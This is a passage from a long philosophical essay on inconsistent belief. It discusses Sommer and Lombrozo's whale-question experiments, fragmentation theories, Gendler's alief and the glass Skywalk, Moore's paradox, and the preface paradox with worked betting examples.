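They thought earlier evidence fell short of this. Vul and Pashler had asked people what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, asked them again, and got different answers. But hardly anyone knows the figure, so both answers were guesses. Other psychologists found that people who agreed more with the theory that Princess Diana was murdered also agreed more with the theory that she faked her own death. Later work traced this correlation almost entirely to people who rejected both theories. If one person strongly disagrees with both and another mildly disagrees with both, their answers are correlated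 even though neither believes either theory. People may also endorse such theories only to express distrust of the authorities.

Researchers have also found people who explain disease both by microbes and by witchcraft. These explanations need not conflict, because someone might use each to explain different illnesses, or think that microbes cause an illness and a witch determines who catches it.

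### Three questions in two orders

Sommer and Lombrozo wrote sets of three related questions, which they called triplets. One of them was:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

The correct answer to each is yes, but someone who pictures a smooth grey whale may well say no to the first. Another triplet asked in which month officials certify the US presidential vote, on what date protesters stormed the Capitol in 2021, and what official event was under way there. Anyone who remembers that protesters stormed the Capitol on 6 January, during the certification, can work out the month, but the question about the month doesn't remind them of the protest.

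Sommer and Lombrozo ran two preregistered studies. In the first, 500 American adults each answered one of four triplets. Some answered in the order above, which hides the link between the questions. The others answered in reverse, so those given the whale triplet considered whether all mammals have hair and whether whales are mammals just before they were asked whether whales have hair. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo never counted a set of answers that included this as inconsistent.

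When people got the questions in the order that hides the link, 20.5 per cent gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent in the reverse order. Only 27 per cent and 39 per cent, respectively, got everything right. Everyone else was wrong but consistent, or didn't know something.

Each participant then saw all three questions again, with their own answers, and could choose any they wanted to change. When the question order hid the link, 23 per cent chose to change at least one answer, compared with 10.7 per cent when the order was reversed. The odds of revising were about seven times as high for people with inconsistent answers as for the others. Of the 83 people who revised, 58 picked an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency, though they didn't have to give a replacement.

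These people may have had consistent beliefs and merely understood a question differently once they saw the others. The second study, with 274 people, tested this by adding triplets designed to cause that confusion. In one triplet, the questions were whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers yes, no and yes probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and has no false belief about male ducks.

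Each participant answered one triplet of each type, in the order that hides the link, and then explained why they had or hadn't revised an answer. Those who revised could say that their answer had been wrong or that they now understood the question differently. Those who didn't could say that their answers were inconsistent but they weren't sure what to do about it, or that each answer was correct on some reading of the question.

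| | Triplets like the one about whales | Triplets like the one about ducks |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed the question | 56% | 87% |

People with inconsistent answers could evidently tell the two kinds of mistake apart, at least partly. Sommer and Lombrozo then counted only those who gave inconsistent answers, saw a need to revise and blamed their own answers. This group was 8 per cent of participants, or about 22 people, which they call a highly conservative estimate of how many had genuinely inconsistent beliefs.

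It is conservative in that it leaves out anyone who believed all three things but wouldn't admit to a mistake. But more than half of the people who gave inconsistent answers to triplets like the whale one blamed the question, with some reason. "Hair" can mean a visible coat, and people often say "all" when they mean "nearly all". The raw figure of about 20 per cent therefore probably overstates how many people had inconsistent beliefs. Some of the 22 may also have guessed, even though they could have answered "I don't know".

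Another doubt is about timing. A man who says that whales have no hair might see his mistake two questions later and wait for the review to correct it, so he may never have had all three beliefs consciously in mind at once. But he didn't learn from the questions that whales are mammals or that mammals have hair. If he already believed both, they were inconsistent with his answer about whales when he gave it, even though he wasn't thinking of them. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that their triplets mostly reveal beliefs that people hold without currently considering them.

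### Why nobody checks all of their beliefs

Sommer and two colleagues had argued in 2023 that consistency among beliefs, rather than inconsistency, needs explaining, because nobody could check all of their beliefs against one another. This argument goes back to the philosopher Christopher Cherniak.

The simplest way to check a set of claims is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. The claims are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. With $n$ logically independent claims, the table has

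$$2^n$$

rows, so each further claim doubles its length. Three claims need 8 rows and twenty need 1,048,576. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ rows a second. If it had been running for 20 billion years, which was his generous figure for the age of the universe, it would have checked fewer than $2 \times 10^{41}$ rows. A table for 138 claims has more than $3 \times 10^{41}$. Cherniak put the contents of a human mind, counting words, facts, memories and goals, at roughly 2.3 million items.

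Truth tables are slow, and there are often shortcuts. If the 138 claims fell into 46 groups of three, and no belief connected one group with another, 46 small tables with 368 rows in total would be enough. But someone would need to know beforehand which claims bear on one another, and Lewis hadn't noticed that connection among his own beliefs. No known method is fast in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as open the question of whether hard problems of this kind have fast solutions.

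A truth table wouldn't reveal the inconsistency about whales. It treats "all mammals have hair" as a single unit that can be true or false whatever whales are like, so one of its rows makes all three claims true. Finding the conflict requires a logic that handles the word "all". Cherniak points out that no method can settle every case in the standard form of such a logic, even with unlimited time.

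People can still check a few beliefs at once. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, drew on the psychology of his day, which distinguished a large long-term memory from a short-term memory that holds about six items. On this model, people can check beliefs for inconsistency only while those beliefs are in short-term memory, and they retrieve them from a long-term memory organised rather like a filing system. Years before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould causes clear spots in a bacterial culture, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under microbiological theory, so they never asked whether mould releases something that stops bacteria.

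### Separate stores or separate occasions

Cherniak's model includes both a narrow short-term memory and a divided long-term memory. Sommer and Lombrozo's account needs only the narrow short-term memory. They propose that people check and correct only the beliefs that are accessible together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) relies instead on the division of long-term memory. Lewis, Egan, Elga and Rayo used fragments to describe what people believe, without saying how a mind stores it. For Bendaña and Mandelbaum, fragments are real, separately accessible stores in memory. The mind automatically starts to remove the conflict between p and not-p if both are in the same fragment, but both can stay if they are in different fragments.

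Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that people open a new fragment in each new environment and file what they learn there under that heading. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, for example, will recall it faster after being reminded of the café. A search checks the headings before their contents and stops at the first match, so most fragments stay inactive most of the time. They use this to explain why people with inconsistent beliefs can still act. If two conflicting fragments become active together, they merge, and the weaker belief is lost or moved elsewhere.

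Bendaña and Mandelbaum's best evidence is an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next said that it had not. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas in their answers, for instance to explain why the fire spread so quickly. More than 90 per cent also remembered the correction when asked about it. Which piece of information they used depended on the question, as it did for Jack and apartment 23-H. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people believed both messages. This evidence is less convincing than the whale study, because people with no other explanation of the fire may have fallen back on the one they had read.

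For the whale triplet, the accessibility account predicts what Sommer and Lombrozo found. Someone who has just thought about mammals and hair will use those beliefs to answer the question about whales, while someone who hasn't may rely on a mental picture of a whale. Seeing all three answers together should lead people to revise their answers.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's prediction is less clear, because it depends on how people sort their fragments. In their theory, people sort them mainly by where they learned things. The theory can therefore predict the same results as the accessibility account, provided that people learned the facts in different places. For example, a woman might have formed her picture of a whale on a boat trip and learned about mammals at school. Asked first about whales' hair, she would activate the boat fragment and say no. Asked in the reverse order, she would already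 have the school fragment active, and might say yes. At the review, both fragments would be active and would merge. Sommer and Lombrozo had no way of knowing whether people had learned the facts in different places. They object that if people sort fragments by topic, everything about whales, mammals and hair probably belongs to one fragment, so the mind should have removed the conflict long before the experiment and nobody should give inconsistent answers in either order. They add that fragments as small as a single statement would explain nothing.

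An experimenter could try to separate the accounts by teaching people two conflicting facts in the same room. If both facts go into one fragment, the conflict should disappear automatically. On the accessibility account, it should last until something brings both facts to mind, but being in the same room might itself do that. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two stores that a person can search only one at a time and one store that a person can search only in part. They also say they have no idea how to distinguish poor searching from poor organisation. Bendana (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, reduces the theory to the claim that people have selective access to their information instead of constant access to all of it. This weaker version includes the accessibility account. The two sides would still disagree about whether beliefs come in lasting groups,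 which Norby doubted and the whale study doesn't settle.

### Whether an inconsistency survives being noticed

Lewis changed his mind as soon as he considered his three beliefs together. Some philosophers think that a disposition to react this way is part of what makes beliefs incoherent. Worsnip claims in *What is (In)coherence?* that mental states are incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who has them together is disposed to give one up under full transparency. Full transparency means that the person knows and consciously believes that they have all of these states, without any self-deception or fragmentation. On this view, people can have incoherent beliefs as long as they don't notice. Someone may occasionally notice and still keep them, because a disposition doesn't always take effect, just as a fragile glass wrapped in foam may not break when it is dropped.

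The revisions in the whale study are what Worsnip would expect, but not everyone revised. The percentages for the first study imply that about 70 people gave inconsistent answers. Only 58 people revised toward consistency, so at least a dozen remained inconsistent with their own answers in front of them. Many of them may not have noticed the inconsistency, or may have read the questions in a way that removed it. In either case, the conditions for full transparency were not met.

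A better test comes from the second study, which let people say that their answers were inconsistent but that they weren't sure what to do. The percentages suggest that only about three people with inconsistent answers to the whale type of triplet chose this option. Even they may not have gone on believing all three answers, since someone who knows that one is wrong, but not which one, may already have stopped fully believing at least one of them. The 8 per cent estimate doesn't help here, because Sommer and Lombrozo included only people who wanted to revise.

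The studies support the claim that people tend to resolve an inconsistency once they see it, at least when little depends on which belief they drop. They don't show that this tendency is part of what believing is. People also correct a spelling mistake when someone points it out, but they do so because they care about spelling correctly, and someone who didn't care would leave the mistake. Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that their participants followed a norm in favour of consistency, which people can break.

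Some people do seem to keep conflicting beliefs even after the conflict is pointed out. *A Patchier Picture Still* reports several cases from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, whose students sometimes refused to give up either of two conflicting answers to a reasoning test, even after she had explained the problem. They may just not have accepted her explanation. Her example of a man named Nishad is harder to dismiss. He wears a charm because he believes that it brings him luck, and he also believes that physical objects have no such power. Heck (2009), writing on AskPhilosophers, mentions people who say they believe that the sentence "This very sentence is not true" is both true and not true, because a simple argument leads to that conclusion. If they are right about what they believe, they haven't overlooked anything, and pointing out the contradiction gives them no reason to revise. Littlejohn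 (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, goes further and argues that it can be rational to believe a set of claims that one knows to be inconsistent. In the whale study, by contrast, nobody had an argument for keeping a hairless whale among the mammals.

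## A visitor who judges a glass walkway safe and will not step on it

Lewis corrected his mental map as soon as he saw what was wrong with it. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk also notice a conflict in themselves, but it persists. The Skywalk, a horseshoe-shaped walkway with a glass floor, opened in March 2007 and extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the bottom. A *New York Times* reporter saw a woman there gripping the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move toward the transparent middle.

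Some visitors to a glass walkway tremble but walk out anyway, and others won't step on it at all. Both may say without hesitation that the glass will hold, and bet on it if asked. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, wrote mainly about those who walk out. She argued that nobody would willingly step onto a platform that high with the slightest doubt about its safety. We can't use that argument to work out what someone who stays off the glass believes, so we have to look at the rest of their behaviour, such as whether they let their children walk out.

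### Two states and one step

On the Skywalk, two opposed states affect the same step at the same moment. The visitor's intention to walk moves her foot forward, while the sight of the drop tenses her muscles to pull it back. Lewis's beliefs about north, by contrast, guided him in different places, and the chess player's beliefs about chess guided different tasks.

Elga and Rayo's table doesn't handle this case easily. The row for stepping onto the glass must contain a single credence that the glass will hold. If the visitor is as sure of the glass as of her own porch, the table gives her no reason to hesitate. If she thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that it will break, she shouldn't step on it, because hardly anyone would take that risk for a view. A much smaller doubt might leave her undecided, but Gendler denies that the visitor is weighing a small risk and hoping for the best,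 as someone playing Russian roulette would. She may be glad to get off the glass, but she isn't surprised that it held.

Gendler uses a story about herself to answer the suggestion that the visitor's beliefs alternate very quickly, so that she keeps forgetting the glass is safe. Gendler had left her wallet at home in New Haven, and a friend in Baltimore lent her some cash. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it, to put the cash in. She reports that she was fully conscious at that moment of where the wallet was. People may be poor judges of the timing of their own thoughts, but a visitor to the Skywalk can say "this is perfectly safe" aloud while she trembles.

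The hesitation also persists when more is at stake. Gendler imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm and that she has to cross a glass bridge to reach him. She thinks she would cross but still shudder, even though she would be as certain of the bridge as if the drop were five feet. Her reaction differs from what the philosopher H. H. Price called a half-belief, which people throw off when circumstances change. He noticed that people who avoid walking under ladders will go straight under one if they are about to miss a train.

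### Belief and alief

Gendler concludes that the visitor has only one belief on the matter, that the glass is safe, but also has a different kind of state, which she calls an alief. An alief is a cluster of associated responses that a person's surroundings or thoughts set off automatically. It typically combines a representation, a feeling, and a readiness to move in a certain way. On the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and an urge to retreat.

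Gendler (2007), in a draft of *Alief and Belief*, adds that an alief activates behaviour directly, without combining with a desire. If so, the visitor's trembling isn't part of the puzzle about action, which concerns how beliefs guide people toward what they want. On Gendler's account, someone who flinches at a drop is no more trying to satisfy a desire than someone who flinches at a loud noise.

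Her best evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. An experimenter poured sugar from one container into two brown bottles while the participant watched. The participant then chose which of two labels to put on each bottle. One label read "sucrose, table sugar", and the other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a skull and crossbones, also preceded by "not". The experimenter stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of fruit drink. People were reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not poison" sugar, though less so than in an earlier study with a label that simply read "sodium cyanide".

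These people had seen where the sugar came from and had attached the label themselves, so they lacked the reason for suspicion that a "not poison" label might give in ordinary life. If their reluctance had come from a belief about what was in the bottle, the word "not" should have removed it. Gendler takes the persistence of their reluctance as a mark of alief. "Not poison" and "safe to consume" may set off different aliefs even in someone who is thinking about how they amount to the same thing.

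She also relies on studies of priming, in which psychologists activate an idea without people realising it. John Bargh and his colleagues had people make sentences out of jumbled words. One group's lists included words about rudeness, another's included words about politeness, and a third's were all neutral. Each person then went to find the experimenter, who kept talking to someone else until the person interrupted or ten minutes had passed. Most of the rude group interrupted, compared with fewer than half of the neutral group and few of the polite group. The groups' ratings of how polite the experimenter was did not reliably differ, so the words don't seem to have changed what people believed about him. This evidence is weaker than the sugar study's, because other laboratories have failed to reproduce some well-known priming results, including Bargh's finding that people walk more slowly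 after reading words about old age.

Alief explains a visitor's trembling better than it explains her refusal to step onto the walkway. Glüer and Wikforss argue that if aliefs are very different from beliefs, the behaviour they explain no longer looks like intentional action. That's no problem for trembling, which isn't intentional. But a visitor who looks at the glass, thinks it over and tells her family to go on without her is acting intentionally.

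### Neither belief nor its absence

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel takes the same view of these cases as of Daniel, who defends low-paid workers but talks down to them. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of class, Black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to change.

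Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say that Juliet believes in racial equality, or to say that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except right after a print job. To predict which side she will take in a debate, it is enough to say that she believes in equality, and a Black student warning another about her class can say that she doesn't. But an accurate description has to specify how she reacts in different circumstances.

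He objects that Gendler divides the mind too neatly. Habits can respond to evidence straight away. For example, someone who has started parking in a new place may turn the right way out of the office without thinking. Considered judgements can resist evidence, and he suspects that Juliet's depends a good deal on her politics. Her considered and automatic responses are also both mixed, since her bias affects her explicit judgements about particular students and she recoils from open racism without thinking.

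A mixture like this would support Schwitzgebel's diagnosis. The visitor's responses are much less mixed. What she says, what she would bet and what she lets her children do all fit the belief that the glass is safe, and only her fear and hesitation don't. Gendler's description therefore suits her better than it suits Juliet. If the visitor also told her children to stay near the rim, or asked the operators for thicker glass, she would be closer to an in-between case.

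### Two contradictory beliefs

*Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) defends a representationalist account, on which a state counts as a belief because of how people acquire, store and change it. *The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas, 2022) reports that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use fragmentation to explain why people's actions don't match what they say. Applied to the Skywalk, this explanation would mean that the visitor has stored both "the glass is safe" and "the glass is not safe", and that both affect what she does. Likewise, Juliet would believe both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not.

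To support this diagnosis, someone would have to show that the state behind the visitor's reluctance behaves like a belief in other ways, such as by playing a part in inference. Suppose she learns that a road bridge on her way home rests on panels of the same glass, hidden under asphalt. If she believes the glass is unsafe, she should be nervous about the bridge too, even though she can't see the drop. If she has only an alief, she will probably drive across without worrying. Gendler says that she might be able to cross a glass bridge herself only by closing her eyes. Closing one's eyes would help someone whose fear depended on seeing the drop, but not someone who believed the bridge was about to break.

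The evidence on prejudice is less clear. Psychologists often measure implicit prejudice with the Implicit Association Test, which compares, for example, how quickly people sort faces and words when Black faces share a key with pleasant words and when they share one with unpleasant words. Schwitzgebel cites Ashby Plant and colleagues to show that such reactions can respond to evidence. They claimed in 2009 that implicit prejudice against Black people fell dramatically with extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Even if it did, seeing an admired Black politician every day for months might change an association by repetition alone. Better evidence for a belief would be a change that followed a single argument and carried over to people and situations the argument hadn't mentioned.

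The visitor's conflict also lasts longer than one version of the theory allows. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that if two conflicting fragments become active together, the mind makes them consistent. But the visitor's two states both stay active, and she keeps trembling, for as long as she is on the glass. A defender could reply that every glance at the drop gives her a new belief that she is in danger, which she then corrects. In that case, her beliefs would be alternating, not active together.

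Bergamaschi Ganapini argues in *Belief's Minimal Rationality* that if an attitude is a belief, a person who detects that it conflicts with other beliefs will feel uncomfortable about the conflict and try to resolve it. She uses this test to exclude the superstition of a man who says that failing to make eye contact during a toast brings seven years of bad sex. He knows that this is false, and the conflict doesn't bother him. The visitor is uncomfortable, but about the drop. She doesn't look for evidence about whether the glass will hold, because she considers that settled. Her reluctance therefore seems to fail the test.

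The diagnosis may still be right for some visitors. In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2013) criticises philosophers for trying to fit every case to one analysis. She argues that the visitor who hesitates and then walks has a belief and an alief, but that a phobic who refuses to step on has contradictory beliefs. In her view, beliefs function to track how things are so that people can act on what they want, while aliefs prepare the body to react faster. A firm refusal isn't just a fast reaction, so she treats it as a sign of belief. This would answer Glüer and Wikforss, since contradictory beliefs could explain a decision.

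### Refusing because of how it feels

A simpler explanation may be that the phobic doesn't want to be terrified. Crane and Farkas point out that beliefs rarely explain an action by themselves. They quote the nineteenth-century philosopher Alexander Bain, who observed that a man may be convinced that giving up stimulants would be good for him and still keep taking them. Likewise, a visitor may be sure that the glass will hold and decide that the view isn't worth ten minutes of dread. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases.

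More generally, Crane and Farkas doubt that the unconscious mind consists of separate states that match the beliefs and desires we ascribe to people. In their view, a person has a large body of dispositions, and saying that she believes something gives a simplified model of them. The model works well when her judgments and actions agree. When they conflict, Crane and Farkas think it is often better to explain her behaviour without asking what she really believes. For example, a man on a hiring committee may favour other men because he feels more comfortable with them, although he is fully convinced that women are equally able.

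This explanation works less well for Juliet as Schwitzgebel describes her. If she simply preferred the company of white students, an insightful comment from a Black student wouldn't surprise her more than one from a white student. Her surprise suggests that she expected less, and expecting is close to believing. Similarly, if a friend coaxed the phobic across the Skywalk and she was astonished that the glass had held, that would support Albahari's diagnosis. If she would cross after taking a pill that removed the fear and dizziness, she was probably avoiding the fear. If she would still refuse, she may well believe that the glass could break.

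### "It is safe, but I don't believe it is"

Perhaps the visitor can describe her own state of mind. G. E. Moore noticed that it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", although both halves can be true together. The usual explanation is that anyone who sincerely asserts the first half expresses the very belief that the second half denies. Fileva and Brakel (2018), in *Just another article on Moore’s paradox, but we don’t believe that*, argue that a visitor called Luke can rationally think a sentence of this kind. Luke knows the engineers' credentials, has watched many people cross safely and lets his own children cross, but he is too frightened to go himself. Their argument has four steps:

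1. Assertions about the world should rest on evidence that other people can share. Luke's evidence is that the Skywalk is safe, so he may assert that it is.
2. What he believes also depends on how things seem to him, and the drop makes the Skywalk seem dangerous. Automatic, associative processes produce this impression, and they are neither rational nor irrational.
3. When an impression is this strong, rationality doesn't require a person to form the opposite belief on the strength of reasoning alone. Only a "hyper-rational" person could do that.
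4. So Luke may think "It is safe, but I don't believe it is" without being irrational.

They support the third step with the example of Kolya Krasotkin, a schoolboy in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who works out that a train can pass over him without touching him. He lies down between the rails and faints as it passes. It would be unreasonable to demand that he have no lingering sense of danger.

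Fileva and Brakel limit the argument in two ways. Luke can't say "It is not safe, but I believe it is", because he has no public evidence that it isn't safe. And a person must still act on strong evidence of harm. A dangerously underweight man who can't stop believing he is fat is irrational if he keeps dieting, but Luke has no pressing reason to cross.

They also reject the rival diagnoses. They think Luke's impression affects his behavior more than an alief would, because it keeps him off the glass, whereas someone frightened by a monster in a film stays in his seat. They also think calling him an in-between case makes him sound merely uncertain, like a business owner who expects a candidate to win but moves his business abroad in case she loses. Schwitzgebel could reply that there are many ways to be in between, and that a full description would distinguish Luke from the business owner.

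The argument is persuasive about Luke's rationality, but it doesn't show that he lacks the belief. Fileva and Brakel reason that if his *only* belief were that the Skywalk is safe, he wouldn't be reluctant. At most, that shows something else is influencing him, and fear would be enough to explain his reluctance. Kolya is an even less convincing case. He chose to lie down in front of a train, which he would hardly have done unless he believed it would miss him, but he didn't choose to faint.

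A third example, about people who refuse to drink from a brand-new toilet in a museum, makes the difficulty plainer. Fileva and Brakel imagine one of them saying "This water is perfectly clean, but I don't believe that it is." Yet they also write that this person believes both that the water is clean and that it is contaminated. If so, the second half of the quotation is false. The accurate report would be "I believe that it is clean, and I also believe that it isn't", which sounds no more rational than the sentences Moore discussed.

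People who say "I can't believe she's dead" while arranging a funeral aren't being irrational. They mean that it doesn't feel true. If Luke means the same, his sentence is sensible but not paradoxical, because nobody thinks that asserting something requires it to feel true. If "believe" covers what he relies on when he bets, gives advice and decides what his children may do, the sentence is false, because he relies on the Skywalk being safe. A visitor who also kept his children off the glass would be a better example of someone who doesn't believe it is safe. But when he said "It is safe", he would seem only to be repeating what the engineers had told him.

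## An author who believes every sentence of her book and also that it contains an error

Lewis corrected his beliefs about Princeton once he saw that they conflicted, and people in the whale study tended to do the same. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who sees that her beliefs are inconsistent and seems right to keep them all. Suppose she has written a long history, and in the preface she thanks her colleagues and takes the blame for the remaining errors.

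1. She has checked every claim in the book, and she believes each of them.
2. She has written similar books before, and all of them turned out to contain mistakes. So she also believes that at least one claim in this book is false.
3. These beliefs cannot all be true. If every claim in the book is true, what she believes in the preface is false.
4. A rational person doesn't hold beliefs that she knows to be inconsistent.
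5. Therefore the author is irrational.

The conclusion is hard to accept because she has done what a careful and modest author should do. If she gave up the belief in the preface, she could not explain why her book should be the exception. She also has no basis for choosing a claim in the book to give up, since she has good evidence for all of them and no idea which is wrong.

Henry Kyburg published a related paradox in 1961, about a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. If it is rational to accept any claim that is more than 99 per cent likely, then it is rational to accept of each ticket that it will lose. If it is also rational to join claims one rationally accepts with "and" and accept the result, then it is rational to accept that no ticket will win, although one certainly will.

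The lottery case is easier to dismiss, because many ticket holders would say only that their ticket will very probably lose. But the historian asserts her claims in print, teaches them and builds further work on them, so it would be odd to say that she doesn't believe them.

### Five hundred and one bets

Suppose that the book makes 500 claims and that the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely. Her credence that the book contains at least one error should then be

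$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

If we count her as believing any claim in which her credence is at least 0.99, she believes all 500 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false. The second belief requires many claims that are independent of each other. With fewer than 459 such claims, her credence in an error would be below 0.99, and with 50 it would be only about 0.4. If all 500 claims came from one chronicle and were true or false together, her credence in an error could be as low as 0.01.

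Now a bookmaker offers her a separate bet on each of the 501 things she believes. She wins $1 if she is right and loses $50 if she is wrong. With a credence of $c$, the average value of such a bet is

$$c - 50(1-c).$$

That comes to $0.49 for each claim in the book and about $0.66 for the claim that it contains an error. So she should accept every bet, and each one is a bet that something she believes is true.

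She can also accept them all at once. If the book has no errors, she wins $500 on its claims and loses $50 on the preface. If it has $k$ errors, where $k$ is at least 1, she ends up with

$$(500-k) - 50k + 1 = 501 - 51k$$

dollars. Five errors, the average number she should expect, would leave her $246 ahead. She loses money only if there are ten or more, and the chance of that is about 3 per cent. There is no guaranteed loss, because her credences are coherent: her doubts about the 501 claims add up to slightly more than 5, and they need only reach 1.

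Her beliefs cannot all be true, but she makes a profit in every possible world where the book has fewer than ten errors. Unlike Lewis, she needs only one row in Elga and Rayo's table, because a single credence function covers all 501 bets and she can place them in one sitting. Her beliefs still cannot form a single fragment in Lewis's sense, because they are inconsistent.

Sometimes an inconsistent set of answers is the best one available. In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Clarke describes a game he takes from the philosopher Richard Foley. Ten cups sit on a table, and the player knows that exactly nine of them cover a pea. For each cup, the player says whether it covers a pea, and wins a dollar if right or loses a dollar if wrong. Saying "pea" every time guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. To give answers that could all be true, the player would have to say "no pea" for one cup.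 That would earn $10 if it was the empty cup and $6 if it wasn't, or $6.40 on average.

### Joining the beliefs together

The author would lose $49.66 on average if she bet at the same odds that all 500 claims in her book are true, because her credence in that should be less than 0.007. Even a bet that two given claims are both true would lose about a cent and a half on average, since her credence that both are true is 0.9801. She should bet on each of the two separately but refuse the joint bet, which pays only $1 for being right twice.

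David Christensen used a story to show what it would be like to live by the conjunction of a book's claims. Talbott (2005) retells it in *Putting Logic in its Place*, a review of Christensen's book of the same title. Professor X knows that every earlier book in his field contained errors, and he expects errors in the new books by two colleagues who check details more carefully than he does. A Society for Historical Exactitude offers a medal and a large sum of money for any book in which nobody finds an error within a year. If X had to believe everything that follows from the claims in his own new book, he would have to believe that he was about to win. He should then turn down a good deal on a used car, because he would expect to be able to afford the car of his dreams soon.

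The author would do better to buy the used car, because a $20,000 prize is worth about $131 to her if reviewers are sure to find any error.

The author can still rely on her book as a whole for some purposes, even though she believes it contains an error. Cevolani's *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox* defends the view that an inquirer can rationally believe or accept a claim that is probably false, as long as it is close to the truth. A conjunction of 500 claims, about five of them false, seems close enough to qualify. It would then be reasonable for her to recommend the book to students, but not to bet that it has no errors, because a single error would lose the bet.

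### Giving up the rule of conjunction

Kyburg's solution was to reject the rule that anyone who rationally accepts several claims may accept their conjunction. The author may then keep all 501 beliefs without believing that every claim in the book is true. The betting example supports Kyburg because it shows how small doubts add up.

Clarke raises a serious objection to the view that rational beliefs need not be consistent. A valid argument shows that nobody can consistently believe its premises and deny its conclusion. If rationality requires consistency, that explains why the argument should persuade anyone. Without the requirement, a reader could tell the historian, "I believe all your premises, I see that your conclusion follows, and I deny it", and it would be hard to say what was wrong with that.

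Christensen answered objections of this kind by applying logic to credences. As Talbott explains, a person's credence in the conclusion of a valid argument should be at least as high as their credence in the premises taken together. For premises with credences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the credence in the conclusion must be at least

$$1 - \big[(1-c_1) + \dots + (1-c_n)\big].$$

Someone with a credence of 0.99 in each of two premises should have a credence of at least 0.98 in a conclusion that follows from them. With 500 such premises, the minimum is 1 − 500 × 0.01 = −4, which is no constraint. This seems right, because people who accept two premises and still deny what follows from them have made a mistake, but someone who doubts the conclusion of an argument with 500 premises may only be cautious.

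Because 0.98 is below the cut-off of 0.99, this answer awkwardly implies that the author can believe two claims and not quite believe that both are true. That sounds worse than saying the same about 500 claims. A defender of Kyburg can reply that the cut-off is arbitrary and that crossing it doesn't change how she acts. For instance, if she stood to lose $49 instead of $50, she should accept the bet on both claims.

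Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, also argues that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, but she mostly sets credences aside. She sees the preface as a conflict between reasoning about particular matters and reasoning about how reliable that reasoning is. She holds that people should be consistent within each kind of reasoning. Someone who finds two conflicting figures while doing their taxes has a simple mistake to fix before they can go on, and a historian who finds two dates for one battle in her notes has to go back to the sources. But if what the historian concludes from the archive conflicts with what she concludes from her record as an author, she needn't have reasoned badly in either case.

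Johnston also denies that people can use only one of two conflicting beliefs at a time. In one of her examples, Joseph is struggling to give up smoking and bets a friend a large sum that he won't smoke for a month. His past failures support the belief that he will smoke again, but he also controls what he does and has resolved to stop, which supports the belief that he won't. Johnston argues that it would be irrational to ignore either belief when deciding whether to bet. He wouldn't need the bet as an incentive if he were simply confident of stopping, and he would be giving his money away if he were simply confident of failing.

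Once Joseph can use both beliefs as premises, something has to stop him from inferring whatever he likes. Johnston accepts that people who combine two ways of reasoning aren't in general permitted to draw every classical inference, and she doubts that there is a fully general account of which ones they may draw. Coherent credences provide an account for the historian, but they can't provide one for Joseph, whose beliefs contradict each other directly. A critic could say that he has a middling credence that he will smoke and makes the bet to lower it. Johnston replies that consistent redescriptions of this kind leave out part of the explanation. In Joseph's case, the missing part seems to be his resolve, and an intention to stop smoking could supply that without a second belief.

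### Keeping the author's beliefs consistent

Clarke defends the requirement of consistency by denying that the author violates it. He imagines a historian, Jennifer, who has just finished a series of lectures on her book. Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance. He says that because she believes each of her claims, she thinks they are all true and has in effect claimed to have made no errors. Jennifer answers that she never said whether she had made errors, that she is sure she has made some, and that she does not want to retract any particular claim. Clarke finds the accusation absurd and the answer reasonable. He argues that if her beliefs were inconsistent, she should find it hard to resist Socrates without admitting the inconsistency.

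Other philosophers had tried to remove the conflict by treating the preface as a belief about the author's beliefs, not about history. Clarke notes that this isn't enough, because an author who has an accurate list of her claims, and knows that a false belief is a belief in something false, can work out that some claim on the list is false.

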